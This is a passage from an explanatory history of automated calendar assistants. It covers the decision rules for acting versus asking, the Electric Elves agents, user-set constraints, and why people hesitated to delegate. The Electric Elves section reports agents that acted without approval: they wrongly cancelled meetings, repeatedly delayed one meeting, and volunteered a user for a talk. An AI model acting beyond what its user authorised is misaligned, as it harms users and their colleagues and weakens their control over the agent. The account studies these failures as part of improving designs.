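PTIME's designers planned to use reinforcement learning to teach it how much to decide by itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different strategies and favours those that turn out well. In 2005 this was a goal of the project, with no results to report. The method is awkward to use in a real calendar, because the program has to make an unapproved change to learn by trial that its user objects to such changes.

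### Making the answer easy to check

A question takes less of the user's time if she can see at a glance what the program has understood. If the program only asks "Shall I schedule this?", she has to reread the emailed request to check whether it has the right day. *Enabling rich human-agent interaction for a calendar scheduling agent* (Faulring and Myers, 2005) addresses this problem with RhaiCAL, an interface for checking and correcting an agent's interpretation of a request.

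The same two researchers later worked on RADAR, whose form-filling screen shows how such checking can work. The email appears on the left and the form on the right, with RADAR's proposed values already filled in. RADAR highlights each proposed value in orange, along with the words in the email that the value came from. When the user points at a value, it and its source turn a darker orange. If an important phrase in the email isn't highlighted, she can see that RADAR has missed it.

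Faulring and colleagues illustrate this with an email from a hotel about one of its meeting rooms. The form proposes a capacity of 20 for a U-shaped seating plan, and links this value to two separate phrases, "20" and "u-shaped setup". It also wrongly proposes that the room has one projector. A thick black border shows that this value differs from the old one. The old value appears beside it, and the user can press a button to restore it. The designers wrote the email to demonstrate the interface and didn't run RADAR's language software on it, so the example shows how a user would correct mistakes but not how often she would have to.

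The screen could also offer a menu of alternative values, so that an agent could show its second and third guesses, but RADAR's agents didn't yet use this feature. It would suit calendar requests, where "next Friday" may have two plausible readings and the user can pick one with a click.

When checking is easier, the program should ask over a wider range of probabilities. If a better screen raises the value of asking by 0.1 in both columns of the earlier table, that range widens from 0.29–0.75 to 0.14–0.875. The program then acts alone less often and misses fewer of the things the user wanted.

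RADAR's agents could do a good deal of preparation without asking, but they generally needed the user's approval for any step that would be visible to other people or systems. The designers reasoned that a visible mistake could embarrass the user or leak private information, and that either might make people distrust the program. Current agents often have similar approval settings.

This rule doesn't require an estimate of the program's confidence, and it stops the most damaging mistakes even when that confidence is high. But it is rather broad. Accepting an invitation to a weekly seminar is visible to others, yet hardly anyone would want to approve it every week. A user who has to approve many harmless steps may start clicking without reading and could then approve a harmful one.

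### Where the probabilities and costs come from

LookOut's rule works only if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when the program gives a probability of 80%, the user wants to schedule something in about 80% of those cases. If the true figure is 60%, then with the utilities in the earlier table, the program acts and gets an average value of 0.60, when asking would have given 0.72. It would make this mistake every time, because the rule has no way to detect overconfidence.

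Horvitz reported no test of LookOut's accuracy or calibration, and its first estimates may have been too high. The initial training set had about 500 messages that were relevant to scheduling and 500 that weren't, but in most inboxes the share of relevant messages is probably well below half. Suppose it is one in ten. If a message gets a probability of 80% based on the balanced set, its wording is four times as likely in a relevant message as in an irrelevant one. Starting from odds of one to nine, this gives odds of four to nine, or a probability of about 31%. The program would open the calendar when the probability barely justified asking. Horvitz doesn't mention a correction for this.

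LookOut kept learning from its user's own email, which should have made its estimates more accurate. It counted a message as relevant if she opened the calendar within a set time after reading it. But if she read her email in the morning and made her appointments after lunch, LookOut would wrongly learn that those messages were unrelated to scheduling.

Mitchell and colleagues checked CAP's ranking more directly by measuring how often the top rule was right on later meetings. That figure can still be misleading when preferences change, because a rule's record may look excellent for weeks after the rule has stopped working.

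LookOut's probability also covered only whether the user wanted to schedule something, so the program could be right about that and still pick the wrong date. If it is 90% sure that she wants an appointment and gets the date right 70% of the time in such cases, the whole action is right only 63% of the time. Horvitz points out that a wrong guess still left the user in roughly the right part of her calendar, where she could correct it. An assistant that sends the invitation itself can't count on her correcting the date first, and it also has to get her preferences right.

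The harm a mistake would do is as uncertain as the probabilities. An unwanted calendar window takes a second to close, and most people would probably find it about equally annoying. The harm from wrongly moving a meeting varies far more, and to estimate it the assistant needs much of the same knowledge about the user that it was already unsure of.

Questions take up attention, and their timing matters. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened LookOut by hand. People took longer over longer messages, until the delay levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to wait until the user had probably finished reading before it offered to help. It could also learn an individual user's timing or wait for a fixed period set by the user. In RADAR, the component that suggested an order of work limited interruptions by ignoring harmless departures from its plan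 and showing a warning only when the user differed sharply from the experts on an important task.

If interruptions are disruptive enough, a program shouldn't ask at all. If the value of asking drops by 0.2 in both columns of the earlier table, perhaps because the user is writing something difficult, asking is never the best option. The program should then go back to a single threshold of 0.53, acting above it and doing nothing below. An assistant might therefore act without asking more often when its user is busy, unless its designers have also lowered the value of an unwanted action at those times, as Horvitz's account of attention suggests they should.

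The rule assumes that every question annoys the user equally, although the tenth in a morning is surely more annoying than the first. It also counts only the immediate value of an answer and ignores that each answer gives the program another example to learn from. These examples help most in the first weeks, when the program has the fewest, so a program that follows the rule will tend to ask too few questions at the start.

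## What went wrong when assistants acted without asking?

LookOut's rule for choosing between acting and asking was designed for a user who would answer a question, which was reasonable for a program on the computer in front of her. But someone who is late for a meeting is more likely to be in a car or a corridor than at her computer, and her colleagues may already be in the room. The Electric Elves project built agents for that situation, and replaced its first version because it failed badly.

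### An agent for each researcher

The project's 2008 retrospective, also titled *Electric Elves*, describes almost a dozen personal agents that ran from June to December 2000. The users were researchers and a project assistant, and each had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday reached its user through a dialog box on her workstation, a Palm handheld or a mobile phone. It estimated her location from her calendar, her computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver outside it.

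Friday's most frequent and hardest decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. It could announce that she was or wasn't coming, delay the meeting, or cancel it, and the other attendees' Fridays then told them. Friday could also order lunch and volunteer its user to speak at a research meeting.

CAP's secretary saw every wrong suggestion before it had any effect. Friday acted without asking, so the people at a meeting might have gone back to their desks before anyone could correct its mistake.

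### Two decision trees and a time-out

The original design took its learning method from CAP. Whenever Friday had a decision to make, it recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked the user what she wanted. C4.5, a successor to the ID3 method in CAP, used these records to grow an "action tree", a decision tree that predicted her choice. Friday also asked whether she would want it to make such decisions alone in future, and C4.5 used those answers to grow a "permission tree". If the permission tree predicted a yes, Friday carried out whatever the action tree predicted. Otherwise it asked her.

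Early tests were promising, but Scerri and colleagues report that people then began turning up to meetings and waiting to hear from a Friday that had asked an absent user a question and was still waiting for the reply. The design didn't cover questions that nobody answered. The researchers added a time limit, so that if the user didn't reply within five minutes, Friday did what the action tree predicted.

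The time-out ended the indefinite waiting but defeated the purpose of the permission tree. Friday asked only about decisions that, as far as it could tell, the user wanted to make herself, and it could now make those decisions when she wasn't there to object.

Five minutes was also very short. The researchers later put the average response time at five minutes for a dialog box on a workstation, an hour for a message to a Palm, and two days for a question about giving a talk. They assumed that a user is as likely to answer in one minute as in the next. With an average response time of *m* minutes, the share of questions still unanswered after *t* minutes is then

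$$e^{-t/m}$$

After five minutes, 37% of questions sent to a workstation would still be unanswered, as would 92% of those sent to a Palm and 99.8% of those about talks. An assistant that stopped waiting then would make nearly every decision about talks or for a user away from her desk.

When the researchers ran this version around the clock, it produced some dramatic failures:

- Milind Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled his meeting with the division director. C4.5 had over-generalised, meaning that it drew too broad a rule from its training examples.
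- David Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. The time-out had forced it to choose, and it chose wrongly.
- A Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everybody else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give. C4.5 had again over-generalised from a few examples, and Friday acted on the result after a time-out.

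More training data might have prevented the over-generalised rules. But Friday would still have acted on the most likely answer without weighing the harm of a mistake, which LookOut's rule took into account.

The assistant could have made all 50 delays without a wrong prediction. If the user was always about to arrive, she might have chosen each five-minute delay herself at that moment. Together, though, the delays add up to about four hours. A human assistant would probably have given up on the meeting, or at least proposed a new time, after the third delay.

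Scerri and colleagues thought that C4.5 might in theory have learned to weigh the possible harms and handle the special cases, but only from a very large amount of training data. Collecting that data in a working office would presumably mean many more wrongly cancelled meetings.

### Planning for no answer

The researchers replaced the single handover with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that each either pass the decision to somebody or change the arrangements with other people. One such strategy is to ask the user, wait five minutes, then decide, which the time-out version of Friday had done for every question. Another is to ask, delay the meeting by fifteen minutes, keep waiting, then decide. The new system chose the sequence and the timing to suit the situation.

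To compare strategies, it needed to estimate how good the user's and the agent's decisions were likely to be, how soon the user might answer, what it cost to keep other people waiting, and what a change of plan would cost and gain. The paper treats time as continuous, but the calculation is easier to follow in equal intervals. If the agent asks, waits up to *n* intervals and then decides for itself, the expected value is

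$$EU(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(1-p)^{k-1}(Q_U-W_k)+(1-p)^n(Q_A-W_n)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the user answers in any one interval, *Q<sub>U</sub>* and *Q<sub>A</sub>* are the values of the user's and the agent's decisions, and *W<sub>k</sub>* is the total penalty for waiting *k* intervals.

For an invented example, let *p* be 0.5, the user's decision worth 10 and the agent's worth 4. The total waiting costs after one, two and three intervals are 1, 2 and 10, with the jump coming when the others have reached the meeting room. If the agent waits up to two intervals, there is a one-half chance of an answer in the first, a one-quarter chance of an answer in the second, and a one-quarter chance that it has to decide alone:

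$$0.5(10-1)+0.25(10-2)+0.25(4-2)=7$$

Acting at once gives a value of 4, waiting up to one interval gives 6, and waiting up to three gives 5.75. Each additional interval brings a one-half chance of replacing a decision worth 4 with one worth 10, an average gain of 3. The delay subtracts 1 for each of the first two intervals and 8 for the third, so waiting up to two intervals is best.

If each interval of waiting carried a penalty of only 1, waiting would always be worthwhile and the agent should never take the decision back. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that when the chance of an answer stays constant and the penalty for waiting doesn't accelerate, an agent that was right to hand over the decision should leave it with the user indefinitely. The first version of Friday, which waited without limit, would therefore have suited a job that met these conditions. It was wrong for meetings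 because the penalty for waiting climbs steeply once people are in the room.

### Why a short delay beats a cancellation

Now suppose the agent can end the wait only by canceling the meeting, and that canceling is worth −20 because it would so often be a mistake. The rest of the example stays the same.

| Longest wait before the agent acts | Agent's action worth 4 | Cancellation worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
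| None | 4 | −20 |
| One interval | 6 | −6 |
| Two intervals | 7 | 1 |
| Three intervals | 5.75 | 2.75 |

Even the third interval is now worth waiting for despite its high delay penalty, because it has a one-half chance of replacing an outcome valued at −20 with one valued at 10. But one time in eight the user still doesn't answer, and the meeting is cancelled after everybody has waited.

Instead, the agent could put the meeting back by two intervals if the user hasn't answered after the first two. Let this cost 3, for the trouble it causes the others. People can go and do something else, so the next two intervals cost 1 each, as the first two did. The agent cancels only if all four intervals pass without an answer. The total costs are 6 after the third interval and 7 after the fourth, which gives

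$$4.5+2+0.125(10-6)+0.0625(10-7)+0.0625(-20-7)=5.5$$

That is twice the value of the best plan without a delay, and the chance of a cancellation falls from one in eight to one in sixteen. The delay would be worthwhile as long as making it reduced the plan's value by less than 14. When the agent can fall back on an ordinary decision worth 4, the same delay is worthwhile only if making it reduces the value by less than 3.

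With a fixed penalty for delays, the agent could keep delaying all afternoon, as the original Friday did. When the two extra intervals run out, another delay, with a penalty of 3, again scores much better than cancelling. The designers therefore increased the penalty for repeated delays and made it infinite for the fourth.

### What the model recommended

The researchers put rough figures for the Elves into their continuous version of the formula. The table gives the value of three strategies in six situations. The units are arbitrary, so the values are meaningful only relative to each other.

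| Situation | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user active in it: | | | |
| in her office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large meeting, user passive in it: | | | |
| in her office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
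| at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 |

Asking and then waiting indefinitely scored −277 in the best case and vastly worse in the others, because the researchers assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. For a large meeting with the user out of the building, asking first was no better than acting at once, because she probably wouldn't answer in time and too many people would be waiting.

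A delay after asking hardly helps in any of these cases. But the calculation assumes that the user stays where she is, and someone on her way to a meeting doesn't. A few minutes later she may have arrived, or moved enough for Friday to make a better guess. The working system often delayed a meeting before asking her anything.

### Choosing an action for every situation

Since the best strategy depends on where the user is, and she keeps moving, Friday needed a plan that could change course. The researchers used a Markov decision process, a standard way to plan a series of actions with uncertain results. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each step. The value of a situation *s* is the value of the best action in it:

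$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

*R* is the immediate reward for action *a*, and the sum is the average value of the situations that might follow. The program starts with rough values and recalculates them until they settle. The result is a policy, which gives the best action for every situation.

One meeting involved 2,800 situations, most of which differed only in the time. Others differed in the user's location, any answer from her, or the meeting's status. The rewards reflected the value of the meeting with and without her, the time others spent waiting, the disruption of rescheduling, and the burden of contacting her, which was greater for a phone message than for a dialog box.

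*Electric Elves* describes one policy in which, if the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks her what to do. If she still isn't there at the start time, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it delays the meeting by fifteen minutes without asking again.

This design deals with each of the earlier failures. The penalty for a wrong cancellation is so high that Friday asks before it cancels. When its own decision is likely to be poor and the user hasn't replied, it can delay the meeting instead of acting on a bad guess. The program also looks ahead and adds up the penalties, so one long delay scores better than several short ones.

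The redesign did this with less learning from the user. Its designers decided how heavily to weigh the main harms, such as wasting a colleague's time or postponing a meeting. The system could learn some probabilities, including how likely a user was to arrive on time. So the improvement came mostly from better accounting for how mistakes and silence harm other people, which no amount of data about one user's choices would have supplied.

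### How well the new version worked

The strongest evidence for the new version is that none of the four failures happened again. Scerri and colleagues report that the remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. The Fridays ordered so many lunches that the owner of a local Subway talked about marketing to computers. Group members also rarely emailed each other about being late, because their agents did it for them.

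Published counts of the meetings differ. Scerri and colleagues report nearly 700 over the seven months and say that about half of most users' meetings were delayed, including regular meetings that somebody cancelled. *Electric Elves* reports 1,128 meetings, of which 285, or about a quarter, were moved. The papers may have counted shared meetings or cancellations differently. In both, the agents made a large share of the changes alone, usually half or more in Scerri and colleagues' account and 230 of the 285 in *Electric Elves*.

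These figures show how often Friday acted, but nobody checked whether users would have made the same 230 automatic changes. There was also no similar group working without the agents for comparison. The users belonged to the research group that built the system, so they understood how it behaved better than most people would. Still, seven months without disasters is meaningful, given how quickly the original version had produced them.

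The researchers also varied the penalties in the program to see how the policies changed. Friday asked most often when the penalty for rescheduling was moderate, because it then needed the user's judgement. With no penalty, it could safely delay the meeting by itself, and with a very high one, it could safely rule out a new time.

Raising the penalty for making colleagues wait produced the same pattern, but for a more worrying reason. When the penalty was low, Friday acted alone because its mistakes did little harm. When the penalty was very high, Friday acted alone because waiting for an answer was penalized too heavily, even though its own decisions were poor. An agent can therefore ask less often without having become more competent.

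Some decisions didn't need this machinery. The group chose speakers for its research meetings by auction, with each Friday bidding according to whether its user was able and willing to speak. Another decision process determined when to close the bidding. Conditions varied so little between auctions that the researchers could replace this process with three lines of code, which gave people some time to respond and then chose a speaker. In a replay of three auctions, the two versions closed within hours of each other. A fixed time-out can therefore work well when situations are alike and the agent makes a decent choice.

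### Where the agents still went wrong

Friday's policy depended on its user's location, which it could infer only from indirect signs. A Palm left in a car reports the car's position. The user's computer may be idle because she is reading on paper, or active because a colleague has borrowed her keyboard. If Friday treats such a sign as certain, it can choose the best action for a situation she isn't in.

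Some users adapted by arriving a minute or two early in case Friday marked them late and moved the meeting. This may have made them more punctual, but they were working around their assistant. It would also have distorted what Friday learned about them, since their arrival times partly reflected their wariness of it.

The designers assumed that a user's answer was correct, so if she asked for fifteen minutes, she would arrive in fifteen minutes. But people often take longer than they say they will. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) cites disaster-response simulations in which human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse, and concludes that agents can neither accept nor reject human input blindly. For Friday, waiting for an answer would be less useful if the answer was unreliable.

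The program also evaluated each decision separately. It calculated the value of asking a question as if it were the only one, even though a user who gets five questions from Friday at once is less likely to answer each promptly. And it didn't account for the possibility that another attendee's Friday might be about to delay the same meeting, which would make the question unnecessary.

Learning could also change an agent's behaviour without warning. In the original design, a few new examples could alter either tree, and the user might learn of the change only when Friday cancelled something that it would have asked about the week before. The redesign relied less on learned rules, which reduced this risk but didn't remove it. When the researchers varied the average time that a user took to answer, the number of situations in which Friday asked stayed fairly flat and then fell sharply at a certain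 point. A program that kept re-estimating that time could therefore suddenly stop consulting its user in many situations after a small change in her habits.

People can get used to a consistent fault, as the early arrivals did. An agent that changes without notice is harder to adjust to, even if the change improves it on average, because the user no longer knows what to check.

### Constraints that the agent could not break

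Some users wanted to be certain that Friday would leave particular decisions to them. As with PTIME's advice, forbidding an action was easier than assigning it a numerical value, and training the agent by example would have meant tolerating its mistakes while it learned. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) argue that people who deal with agents want guarantees of safety, possibly beyond what the agent's own calculation would provide, so they let users set constraints.

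A constraint could forbid or require a situation or an action. Several users forbade their Fridays from moving meetings to lunchtime. If a user knew she always answered from her office, she could forbid Friday from doing anything except asking her when a meeting was due to start and she was there. Another constraint applied if Friday had already told the others whether its user would attend, and it required Friday to ask the user five minutes before the meeting.

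To enforce prohibitions, the program first marks every situation the user has forbidden, then rules out any action that has any chance of leading to a marked situation. If that leaves a situation with no permitted action, the program marks that situation too, and it repeats the process until nothing changes. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected value from those that remain, so no reward, however large, can outweigh a prohibition.

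Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following such a policy has zero probability of breaking a prohibition if its starting situation is unmarked. If a prohibition conflicts with a requirement, the prohibition takes priority, and the calculation reveals the conflict so that the agent can tell the user.

The constraints still left Friday many decisions. Together, the users had produced ten different constraints, more than any one of them had been able or willing to supply. Applying all ten to one version of the meeting problem eliminated 1,180 of its 2,760 situations and reduced the average number of available actions in the rest from about 3.3 to 2.5. The constraints also made planning faster, by 28% in this version, because the program had fewer possibilities to compare.

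Constraints also partly remedy unannounced changes. Friday's policy may change as its estimates shift, but it still can't move a meeting to noon if its user has forbidden that. The user can predict this without knowing what Friday has learned.

The proof applies only to situations as the program represents them. To follow a ban on lunchtime meetings, Friday needs only a correct clock. To follow "Don't act alone while I'm in my office", it must also detect that the user is in her office. If it wrongly places her in the car park, it will act alone without breaking the constraint as the program represents it. A ban tied to the time or to the type of action is therefore safer than one tied to the user's apparent location.

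A prohibition can also shift the harm to other people. If a user never allows her agent to act without her, she is safe from an unwanted cancellation. But if she doesn't answer, her colleagues wait in the meeting room without knowing whether to start, as they did on the original Friday, before the time-out.

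## Why were people reluctant to hand over their calendars?

The first users of Electric Elves worked on the project, yet several still forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Of the 178 people who used Calendar.help in its last trial, 83 made only one request. Usage logs like these show that people held back or stopped, but not why. Researchers have suggested four reasons: people doubted that the program would get things right, they wanted authority over their own time, they couldn't see why the program acted as it did, and they didn't want it to expose them to other people.

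A more accurate learner would reduce doubts about competence, but it would do little for users who want to make the final decision however good the program is. It could also make exposure worse, because a program that has learned more about its user can reveal more. The evidence for the four reasons is uneven. Some comes from interviews, mostly about ordinary shared calendars, and some comes only from what designers noticed when people tried their systems.

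### Who does the work and who benefits

Some refusals had little to do with trust. Grudin's *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988) examined software for computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), including the automatic meeting scheduler in many office calendar systems. The organiser entered a list of names, and the program looked for an hour when everybody was free. Grudin expected it to go largely unused, even though it didn't try to learn anyone's preferences.

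His explanation was that the benefit goes to the person who calls the meeting, generally a manager, while everybody else has to keep an electronic calendar they wouldn't otherwise need. He drew on field reports by Susan Ehrlich, who had found that electronic calendars were kept mainly by managers and executives with secretaries to do it for them. If a manager tried to schedule a meeting with subordinates, their calendars would be empty, so the program would treat every hour as free and book them into conflicts.

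Grudin asks whether a system is worth having if each member of a group must spend an hour a week on it to save one person an hour. He also asks whether the answer changes if that person is a vice president. Managers decided which features to build, and they could see the benefit to people like themselves more easily than the extra work for others.

This obstacle later shrank. Palen and Grudin report in *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software* that nearly everyone in two large organisations used the shared calendar, although management hadn't required it. People adopted it partly because it was easy to use and had many features. Blandford and Green (2001) note in *Group and Individual Time Management Tools* that Palen and Grudin also identified peer pressure as a factor. The university staff and students in *An Exploratory Study of Personal Calendar Use* (Tungare, Pérez-Quiñones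 and Sams, 2008) also kept calendars voluntarily.

Some people still did calendar work that mainly benefited others. Blandford and Green interviewed sixteen staff in a British university's computer science department, and three of them put entries in the shared diary only so that other people could see them. An assistant can add to this imbalance. Calendar.help saved the organiser a few minutes per meeting, but invitees still had to compare times and answer reminders, so they had reason to dislike it even when it represented the organiser perfectly.

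### Would it get things right?

Kozierok and Maes, who designed the MIT agent, treated reluctance mainly as doubt about competence. They compared the agent to a new secretary. At first the user does most of the scheduling herself, and she hands over more decisions as the agent's suggestions improve. She can hand over none until she is confident in it. This assumes that people need to see a record of good predictions before they'll delegate. That's plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it because the users were simulated and couldn't trust or distrust the agent.

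Real users had good reason to doubt these assistants. CAP's suggestions were wrong more often than right, and the first version of Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director.

People probably also judge an assistant's competence by things unrelated to learning. In *Designing for Usability of an Adaptive Time Management Assistant*, Weber and Yorke-Smith (2009) describe redesigning a calendar tool after studying what help its intended users wanted, how they scheduled, and how they liked to receive reminders. They concluded that usability is very important in getting people to adopt such a tool and keep using it. They also warned designers not to neglect simple problems just because solving them takes no sophisticated AI. A user who misses an appointment because of a late reminder is unlikely to let the same program reschedule her meetings, however well it has learned her preferences.

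Their conclusions are better grounded than a designer's guess because they asked the intended users. But people can want help with a decision without being willing to hand it over. The PTIME team met similar practical problems. *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (Berry, Conley and colleagues, 2006) lists usability and robust execution among its challenges, alongside the more academic ones of coordinating agents and reasoning about constraints.

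Calendar.help's users tended to avoid it for meetings with people senior to them. They may have feared that it would make a mistake, which would be more embarrassing in front of someone senior. They may also have worried that a senior person would find it rude to hear from an assistant at all, and a more accurate program wouldn't help with that.

### Keeping the last word

The best evidence that people wanted authority as well as accuracy comes from managers who were already delegating most of the work. Grudin reports Ehrlich's finding that for managers "free time is never really free". Booking an apparently open hour without permission could be enough to make a manager reject the whole system, even though the scheduling program had correctly read the hour as empty.

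This could also be described as a failure of competence, since a better program might have learned that the manager keeps Thursday afternoons clear to think or deal with problems. But the managers may have objected to whose purposes the scheduler served. They let their secretaries fill and rearrange their calendars, but a secretary works for the manager, whereas the automatic scheduler let anyone who wanted the manager's time take it. Ehrlich's managers had no learning agent of their own, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted one as they accepted their secretaries.

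Blandford and Green found a similar pattern. They interviewed sixteen people: four managers, four personal assistants, three group leaders, and five lecturers and research fellows. The department had used the same shared diary system, Meeting Maker, for more than two years. By default, everyone could read everyone else's diary but usually couldn't write in it. Managers could give their assistants permission to write, but most assistants logged in as the manager instead, which they found easier and more reliable.

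PTIME left the final choice to its users. According to Yorke-Smith, it typically showed them ten candidate schedules and offered new ones each time they added or changed a detail. This kept users in control but gave them ten schedules to read. Someone who mainly wants the power to refuse might prefer one suggestion and a button to reject it.

### Shneiderman against Maes

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes, who had helped design the MIT scheduling agent, debated at two conferences whether software should act for its users at all. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Direct manipulation is Shneiderman's 1982 term for interfaces where people point at what they want, see the result at once, and can undo each step.

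Shneiderman said responsibility would be the central issue. He wanted users to understand what was on the screen, predict what the system would do, and feel in control, so that they would be willing to take responsibility for the outcome. CHI 97 (1997), which hosted the second debate, summarised his side's view in its press release as the belief that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment".

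Shneiderman showed a display of 4,700 young offenders' records, plotted by age and by how many days the authorities had taken to decide on a treatment plan. Many cases had taken longer than the 25 days the rules allowed. The display also showed yellow lines that the researchers first took for a bug. The lines were actually groups of young people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

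Maes replied that this style of interface came from a time when everything on a computer stayed where its user had put it. The web changed constantly and had no overall structure, so she thought nobody could usefully put it all on a screen. Users were also becoming less expert and had more to keep track of. She said that people with too much to do delegate even the tasks they could do themselves, as professors do with students and assistants. This is her strongest argument, and it fits calendars well because a user who insists on controlling every step has to be involved in every step, including repeated reminders to people who haven't replied.

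Shneiderman's best reply concerns his own autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent that he was perfectly happy to use. Alan Wexelblat took pictures with it during the debate, and Shneiderman later found that most of the slides were out of focus because the camera had focused on the poster behind the speakers, which was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman accepted part of the blame for not explaining how the camera focused, and suggested that Wexelblat and the manufacturer might share the rest. An agent that declines invitations can fail in the same way if it follows a rule that its user doesn't know about and she discovers the result too late to correct it.

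Neither Shneiderman nor Maes presented evidence about how people run their calendars. Shneiderman's examples were about exploring data, where users need to look through the information themselves. Deciding which of two meetings to give up is somewhat similar, because it helps to see the whole week. Maes has the better case for tasks such as chasing five people for replies, which don't involve that kind of exploration. Her own scheduling agent also let users choose how much to delegate, so the two positions were closer than the debate's title implies. But that choice gives users control only if they can tell what each option will do.

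### Settings with invisible effects

PTIME's designers reported that users would not change its autonomy settings when they couldn't see what the change would do. This seems sensible, because a user offered a setting like "choose times for routine meetings without asking" doesn't know which of her meetings the program would treat as routine, or what times it would pick. If she leaves the setting off, nothing bad happens, but she also never finds out how well the program would have done, which might have ended her reluctance.

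Designers observed this but published no count of the users who hesitated. Another, more ordinary explanation is that people leave most settings in most software alone.

One remedy is to show what a setting would have done in the past. To use invented figures, PTIME might have shown a user that the setting would have booked fourteen meetings without asking last month, and that she had chosen a different time for two of them. She would probably learn more from the two exceptions than from the overall success rate. If both were meetings with her boss, she could exclude her boss and turn the setting on for everyone else.

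Better evidence comes from people who had used CALO, the larger assistant that PTIME belonged to, because their concerns came from experience with a working system rather than opinions about a hypothetical one. *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008) studied CALO's test users and identified eight themes that significantly affected their trust in it. It concluded that an agent able to explain itself could address most of the users' concerns. That conclusion is an inference from the concerns. A stronger test would give explanations to only some users and compare how many decisions each group handed over.

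Explanations also need to help users predict what an agent will do when it acts alone. The MIT agent could justify a suggestion by pointing to a similar past meeting, which helped a user judge that suggestion but not the agent's future decisions. Kozierok and Maes hoped that users would gradually form an idea of how the agent made decisions, because its abilities developed slowly enough to follow. But the agent weighed thirty-two features, and the weights changed overnight, so users could form only a rough idea.

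Explanations can also lead people to trust a program more than they should. If Friday had listed two similar meetings that its user really had cancelled as the reason for cancelling the director's meeting, the decision would have seemed more reasonable even though it was still just as wrong.

### What a shared calendar gives away

An explanation that satisfies the user may offend someone else. For example, "Declined because you usually decline Martin" is useful to the user but awkward if Martin sees it.

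Ordinary shared calendars had already raised this kind of problem. Palen (1999) argued in *Social, Individual and Technological Issues for Groupware Calendar Systems* that a shared calendar helps colleagues coordinate with a person but also lets them judge how she spends her time. Blandford and Green interviewed university staff, who described various ways of using the shared diary to present an acceptable image of themselves.

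Blandford and Green also recount an earlier field test by Beard and colleagues, in which fifteen people used a shared scheduler for four weeks. Users gave each entry a priority, and the scheduler drew higher-priority entries more opaquely. When it overlaid several calendars, the most transparent times were the best for a meeting. Some users inflated an event's priority in case the person they were meeting saw the calendar and got the wrong impression. "Priority" also confused people because it could mean how important an appointment was or how hard it was to move.

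A learning assistant that took those labels at face value would learn what its user wanted her colleagues to think. It might then protect a meeting she had rated highly to be polite and move one she cared about. Studies of fifteen or sixteen people can't show how common such labeling is, but they do show that people did it in ordinary use, when they had no learning agent to worry about.

### How the MIT agents exchanged ratings

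The MIT agents went further than a shared diary, because they also exchanged numerical ratings of people's importance. The organizer's agent requested two sets of ratings from the other agents: a score out of 100 for each free slot, and a rating of each participant's importance. Each agent rated a slot by predicting how its user would respond to an invitation for that time. The organizer's agent then multiplied each person's slot ratings by the total importance the other participants had assigned to that person, added up the results for each slot, and proposed the slot with the highest total.

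Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom want to meet, and only one slot on Monday and one on Tuesday are free for all three. The invented ratings are:

| | Importance to Ruth | Importance to Sam | Importance to Tom | Total weight | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | – | 60 | 70 | 130 | 50 | 60 |
| Sam | 80 | – | 50 | 130 | 40 | 60 |
| Tom | 10 | 20 | – | 30 | 90 | 10 |

The two slots score

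$$C(\text{Monday})=130\times50+130\times40+30\times90=14{,}400$$

$$C(\text{Tuesday})=130\times60+130\times60+30\times10=15{,}900$$

The meeting goes to Tuesday, which Tom strongly dislikes, because Ruth rated his importance at only 10. If she had rated it at 30, Monday would have won by 16,200 to 16,100. Simply adding the slot ratings would also have favoured Monday, by 180 to 130.

If Tom calls the meeting, the other agents send Ruth's 10 and Sam's 20 straight to his agent. The agents communicated by automatically generated email sent to calendar mailboxes, which either the agent or its user could deal with. Kozierok and Maes don't describe any safeguard for the ratings once they left their owner's agent. Some of the ratings also came from corrections a user had made in what probably felt like a private exchange. If Ruth had told her agent that it overestimated Tom's importance, that correction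 would be part of the number in his mailbox.

Hiding the ratings wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose Tom knows how much the others like each day. Since Tuesday won, he can work out that

$$10\,w_{\text{Ruth}}+20\,w_{\text{Sam}}>80\,w_{\text{Tom}}$$

If he assumes that Ruth and Sam count equally, he must count for less than three-eighths as much as either of them. A few more meetings would narrow the range.

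The formula uses only each person's total weight, so the agents could have shared totals and kept the individual ratings secret. Totals hide individual ratings better in a large group than in a small one. Ruth knows she gave Tom 10, so if she sees his total of 30, she can work out that Sam gave him 20.

People who expect their ratings to leak have a reason to be polite and rate one another highly. If everyone rates everyone else's importance at 80, all three weights become 160, so the formula picks Tom's Monday slot, as simple addition would, and the ratings have no effect. The inflated priorities in Beard and colleagues' field test suggest that real users would inflate these ratings too.

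### Leaks and excuses in Electric Elves

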